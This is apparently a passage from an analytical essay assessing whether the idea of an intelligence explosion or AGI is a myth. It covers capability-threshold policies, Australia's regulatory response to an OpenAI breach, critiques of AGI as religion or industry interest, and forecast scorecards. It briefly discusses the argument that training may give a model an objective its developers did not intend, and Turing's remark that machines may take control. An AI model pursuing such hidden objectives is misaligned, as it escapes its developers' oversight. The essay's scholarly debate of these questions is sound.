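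Pluralists still have reason to fear general systems, and Oldenburg and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They note that many researchers may take both kinds of risk seriously. Someone can deny that hacking, persuasion and laboratory work have any common measure and still notice that one model does all three. Pluralists even have an extra reason for caution, because if abilities are unrelated, a model that is harmless in ten fields may not be harmless in the eleventh. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism makes it hard to judge whether a machine will become dangerous.

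Realism does not have to lead to fear, either. A realist who rejected the orthogonality thesis might expect a more intelligent machine to have better values too.

The paper also ties one well-known worry too closely to realism. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a model with an objective different from the one its developers intended. Oldenburg and colleagues say that capable systems would "inevitably" develop such an objective if intelligence followed universal principles. But Hubinger and colleagues discussed what would make it more or less likely, and their argument does not require any universal principle of intelligence.

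Oldenburg and colleagues expect realists to favour regulating AI by what a system can do and pluralists to favour regulating each use. They give the EU's AI Act as an example of the second approach, though the final Act also includes rules for general-purpose models. The Medicare case shows a gap in regulating only by use. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. A law on how hospitals or insurers use AI wouldn't have covered an agent that was not yet in use.

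### Policies that draw a line

Many safety policies set limits at particular levels of capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, has separate limits for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it doesn't depend on danger lying on a single scale. It classes self-improvement as critical if, among other things, AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months. Such a speedup would be alarming whether or not progress had become self-sustaining.

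Limits like these can make sense even if nothing abrupt happens when a system reaches them. The risk of a crash rises smoothly with the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, but police still need a number to enforce. If the number is slightly too high, a few more people crash, and the government can lower it later. A mistake about a real self-improvement threshold would do more harm and be harder to correct. Unlike Fermi's team, AI developers don't know where their threshold would be, so they would need to stop much further from it.

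Limits based on the size of a training run are harder to defend if there is no size at which intelligence takes off. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Any fixed limit will miss more and more capable models as training methods improve. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would at least account for better pretraining, though not better reinforcement learning.

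Australia's response to OpenAI's breach doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for poor security, for refusing independent checks of their models, or for failing to report incidents quickly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says official documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models of the day, so the definition changes as the technology advances. The article also reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. A government review has suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

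Rules like these let governments learn from each incident before a worse one happens, so how well they work depends on how fast AI improves. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates it has recently, it improves about 1.4-fold in the 83 days that OpenAI took to report the breach. If it doubled every month, it would improve more than sixfold in that time. Yudkowsky concludes from the intelligence explosion thesis that reacting to AIs and restraining or punishing them probably won't work in the long run. Someone who expects slower growth can put more trust in inspectors and fines.

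## The charge that the idea is a myth

Critics who call the idea a myth usually mean more than that it is false. Kevin Kelly's essay against "thinkism" has the word in its title and mostly argues about facts, but other writers use it to make at least four different accusations:

1. The central terms have no agreed meaning.
2. Nothing could refute the idea, because believers keep moving the date and the goal.
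3. It is a religion in technical language.
4. It serves the interests of the people who spread it.

All four could be fair even if machines do one day outperform people at everything.

The critics also have different targets, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. In the chapter "The AGI Mythology" (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, mainly attacks the belief that AGI is close and inevitable. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the AGI in SpaceX's pitch to investors as "omniscient and omnipotent", which is the most extreme form of the no-ceiling claim. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski objects to treating intelligence "like CPU speed", and so to the single-quantity claim.

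### Terms without an agreed meaning

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain why definitions of AGI keep diverging. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes something and judges it. Health is another example. To call a piece of behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is worth having, so people with different values will define intelligence differently, and more research won't bring them together. Their survey includes most of these tests for human-level AI:

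| Who proposed it | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, 2005 | Perform the jobs that people ordinarily do |
| Steve Wozniak, 2010 | Go into an average American home and make coffee |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, 2023 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, in an agreement reported in 2024 | Generate at least $100 billion in profit |

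A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test without being able to make coffee, and a household robot might do the reverse.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the vagueness also damages research. If researchers don't say exactly what they are looking for, they can't say in advance which result would count against them, and almost any good score looks like progress. Using ordinary words such as "imagination" makes this worse. The paper cites researchers who credited a model with imagination because it could connect objects in a picture with their wider setting, without checking whether this resembled human imagination. It also lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data, and accepting many kinds of input, so two teams can both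 report progress towards generality while measuring different things.

They extend this complaint to the formula claim, listing Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" among the proposals that present a choice of values as a purely technical matter. The mathematics partly supports them, because someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice can reverse the ranking of agents.

Vague concepts can still support predictions. Doctors and patients disagree about what health is, yet smoking damages it on nearly any definition. Scott Alexander made a similar point when he compared intelligence with strength. Vagueness causes the most trouble in borderline cases. Two people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 may expect the same machines and differ only about what to call them. But if one expects machines that can run a company and the other expects machines that still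 can't book a flight, they have a real disagreement, however they define AGI.

A defender could also offer a better definition, and the 2025 paper admits that it can't rule out that this would succeed. It still recommends giving up AGI as a goal, because people want the goal to unite the field behind one vision, whereas the paper argues for many specific ones. It adds that people attach such large hopes and fears to the words "intelligence" and "general" that careful definitions won't control them. These are reasons not to aim at AGI, but they don't show that AGI is impossible, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

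*Unsocial Intelligence* warns that sceptics, too, risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. If the term means many different things, there is no single myth to debunk. LeCun and Hassabis, for example, spent part of their dispute over general intelligence disagreeing about what the phrase meant.

### Dates and goals that move

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy. Conspiracy theories survive failed predictions because believers can always adjust the details. In his account, AGI's supporters do the same. When a promised date passes, they name another, and they can also change what they were promising.

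Many predictions of when AI would reach a milestone have been wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

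These forecasts had dates, so they could be proved wrong. No amount of waiting can disprove the undated claim that AGI will arrive eventually, and neither can a missed date. The computer chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted within ten years arrived after 39. A website that collects only failed forecasts can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

Failed predictions should still make a believer less confident. Suppose a believer gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, a 10 per cent chance of arriving later and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. If ten years pass without it, only the last two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so the believer should now think there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will never come. Someone who instead announces another 80 per cent chance for the next ten years, without any new evidence, is doing what Heaven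 describes.

Not every recent forecast has been pushed back. In 2026 one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters brought his date for automated software engineering forward by more than a year. Companies have also made the goal easier to reach. Monroe (2026) reports in a hostile blog post, *The AGI Inquisition*, that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to the release of GPT-6 Astra by declaring that we had "entered the age of AGI". Yet in October OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most research tasks of more than two hours, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise of systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Heaven's complaint is reasonable if the company that sells a product also decides when it has met the standard.

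Some of the more specific claims are testable. Careful experiments that found returns to research well below 1 would be evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. Comparisons of models of different sizes have already provided evidence against the idea that general ability appears at a single size. The claim that "superintelligence will solve our problems" is much harder to refute because it includes no date and no list of problems.

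### The form of a religion

Cegłowski begins with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and they could trust the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. He then describes two ways to judge a strange but persuasive argument, using the example of robed visitors who come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view examines their reasons. Someone taking the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult even if nobody can find the flaw in their argument.

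Cegłowski thinks that belief in superintelligence, seen from the outside, is "a form of religion". In his account, its god knows everything and can do anything, and its believers must act at once, have the fate of the world depending on them, and need money. They can also look forward to immortality, and he counts four routes to it, including medical nanotechnology and resurrection from data about the dead.

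Later writers make the same comparison. Lindsay (2025) uses "eschatology", the theological word for beliefs about the end of the world, in the title of *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, and says the "white hot" excitement about AGI makes him suspicious. Maréchal calls the beliefs cult-like and argues that people now treat some of their conclusions as settled fact, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology ever.

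The idea does resemble a religious myth, and the resemblance is some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often justified alarms look religious too. Suppose that one alarm in ten is justified, and that 90 per cent of false alarms but only half of justified ones attract prophets and talk of salvation. Seeing these signs should then lower the chance that an alarm is justified from 10 per cent to about 6. That is a reason for more scrutiny, but it can't settle the matter, since nuclear weapons were a real danger and also inspired a great deal of apocalyptic preaching.

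Cegłowski grants many of the argument's premises. He accepts that minds are ordinary physical systems, that evolution needn't have reached the limit of intelligence, and that computers have plenty of room to improve. Just as engineers built motorcycles that outrun cheetahs, in his view, they might build minds that evolution could never have reached. He thinks the best possible mind could be twice or 60,000 times as clever as ours, and that nobody knows how to find out.

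He objects mostly to the later steps. He argued that intelligence may not bring control over others, since even a brilliant person can't talk a cat into a carrier. It may not bring ambition either, as his cleverest roommate spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. He also argued that nobody could keep improving a trained neural network except by retraining it on more data. This last objection has held up least well, because AI agents can now help design and run the retraining, though it is still unclear whether this will become self-sustaining.

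The comparison with 1945 also weakens Cegłowski's case. The physicists dismissed the danger only after they had done the calculation. Nobody can do an equivalent one for AI, so their calm does not justify the same calm now. His other use of the story is more convincing. He imagines scientists so worried about igniting the atmosphere that they forget they are building nuclear weapons, and fears that talk of superintelligence will similarly distract people from surveillance and other existing harms.

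### Whose interests it serves

The AI Now Institute sets out this accusation in the most detail. It argues that companies use the promise of AGI to keep money flowing into chips and data centres, since almost any cost looks small beside a machine that will solve everything. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, as an example. Announcing the Stargate data-centre project beside President Trump in January 2025, Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow.

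The institute also thinks the promise weakens regulation, because governments that believe they are in a race have an excuse not to address present harms. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build data centres and let AI solve it. His argument leaves out the political work of cutting emissions and rehousing people after floods.

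Belief in AGI then sidelines people who know a subject well. If a machine will soon be expert in everything, nurses seem to have little to add about how hospitals should use it. In one case the institute describes, researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had produced more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists with the specialist knowledge that the work lacked checked it and criticised it for overlooking systematic errors.

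An older precedent is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly because it feared Japan would get ahead in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, everyone now accepts that the initiative failed even by its own standards.

Several writers extend the charge to warnings of catastrophe, because a product that could destroy the world sounds impressive. O'Sullivan, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, finds it suspicious that the people who warn most loudly are also "building the very systems they warn against". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

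In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace much of the motivation for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven related movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of eugenics survive in the effort to build AGI, and that developers use the language of safety to escape responsibility for the harm they do. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety. A summary by Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone linked to the ideologies holds all of their views.

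Even if this history is right, it can't show that AGI is impossible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation, and critics of the general factor rely on correlations as much as its defenders do. An idea's origins matter more when people are choosing what to build and who should decide. Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history either, since the 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommends specific goals, but on different grounds.

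Similarly, a financial motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. If a chief executive would say that AGI is near whether or not it is, hearing them say so shouldn't shift our opinion in either direction. The same applies to a company that calls the danger a myth because it wants to avoid regulation.

Some of the warnings have come from people with no AI product to sell. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Independent critics can also have interests, since they sell books and raise donations, but these aren't the interests AI Now describes.

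Opinions also don't divide neatly between the industry and its opponents. On 14 September 2026, two left-wing American publications took opposite sides. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that the debate over apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) tells readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

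The institute could answer that its complaint is about the effects of warnings of catastrophe, which may make AI seem powerful and attract investment even when the person giving them is sincere. But these warnings have also helped to produce laws such as California's SB 53, so their overall effect on the industry isn't obvious.

### Testing the charge against forecasts

Many critics also believe that AI progress is shallower or slower than the companies say. This belief is separate from the four accusations, and forecasts can test it.

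In 2025 the critics could cite expert opinion. The AI Now chapter refers to a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding concerns only one route to AGI, so it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible. Respondents could also have meant quite different machines by "AGI", and "current approaches" is just as loose a term. If a system trained mostly by reinforcement learning met everyone's definition of AGI next year, those who had doubted scaling could reasonably say that the question hadn't covered such a system.

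Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and two of his own forecasts fell far short:

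| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
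| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, with a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. This makes a poll of researchers from that period much weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the AAAI's respondents were wrong about scaling.

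Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score. The benchmark rows also overlap, since most of them measure mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. The revenue figures are better evidence that people find the systems useful, because customers have little reason to pay for a high score on a mathematics test.

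A second scorecard seems to give the opposite result, though the two can both be right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four of them as wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei had expected it to be writing 90 per cent of code by then. But five predictions is a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

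Results in mathematics count against the view that AI models are shallow and their progress is an illusion. The AI Now chapter refers to "the shallowness of today's AI models" and endorses the argument that AI can't create anything, only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. It dismissed FrontierMath as a test of closed questions, which was a fair objection in 2025 because the people who set the problems already knew the answers. Todd himself had expected a wider gap between solving such problems and making original discoveries, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small, and models went on to solve problems that nobody had solved before. If a new proof is only a remix of old ones, then so is most human mathematics, and calling AI's work a remix doesn't identify anything AI can't do.

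The AI Now chapter's more ambitious comparison still holds. The chapter called benchmarks poor substitutes for fulfilling promises to cure cancer or solve climate change, and AI has done neither. The last row of Todd's table also fits what Narayanan and Kapoor have said about slow adoption.

None of this affects the complaints about definitions or political use. A score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath doesn't settle what "AGI" means, or whether nurses should have a say in how their hospital uses AI. If anything, faster progress makes the political questions more urgent, because a company has more influence when its powerful product actually exists.

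The forecasts also don't confirm the idea of a critical mass. Todd attributes part of his error to misreading a steady trend. He says that on the scale where progress was steady, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large as a rise from 10 to 20, so scores that had barely moved were about to climb quickly. He also finds that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and capability explodes. That makes it one of the most accurate forecasts so far. But the explosion was due in 2027, so the scenario's accuracy up to now is little evidence that the explosion will happen.

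### What would change a critic's mind

Heaven's complaint about irrefutable beliefs also applies to critics. The AI Now chapter asks how anyone would know if AGI had arrived and criticises the existing tests, but proposes none of its own. In a note it mentions one from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10 per cent. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years. An AI could not pass this test by being trained for it, but a very capable one might fail it for years while factories and regulators caught up.

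Gebru and Torres's case is historical and moral, so no benchmark result should change their minds, and they don't need to name one that would. Critics who predict what AI won't be able to do should name one, because results can prove them wrong. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but it came true within about a year.

But Marcus has said what would prove him wrong on a wider range of tasks. At the end of 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Marcus loses if AI can do at least eight.

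The 2025 paper quotes François Chollet's proposal that we will have AGI when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but impossible for AI. His test has no deadline, but for short questions that point may be close, since in *Humanity's First Exam* the best models got nearly everything right on a single try.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about election forecasting is another claim that could turn out to be false. They have also rejected support they hadn't earned. In August 2025, many people disappointed by GPT-5 took it as a sign that AI was a normal technology after all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told those readers that they might not have understood the thesis, which was about how slowly technologies change societies. A weak model had no more bearing on that than a strong one would.
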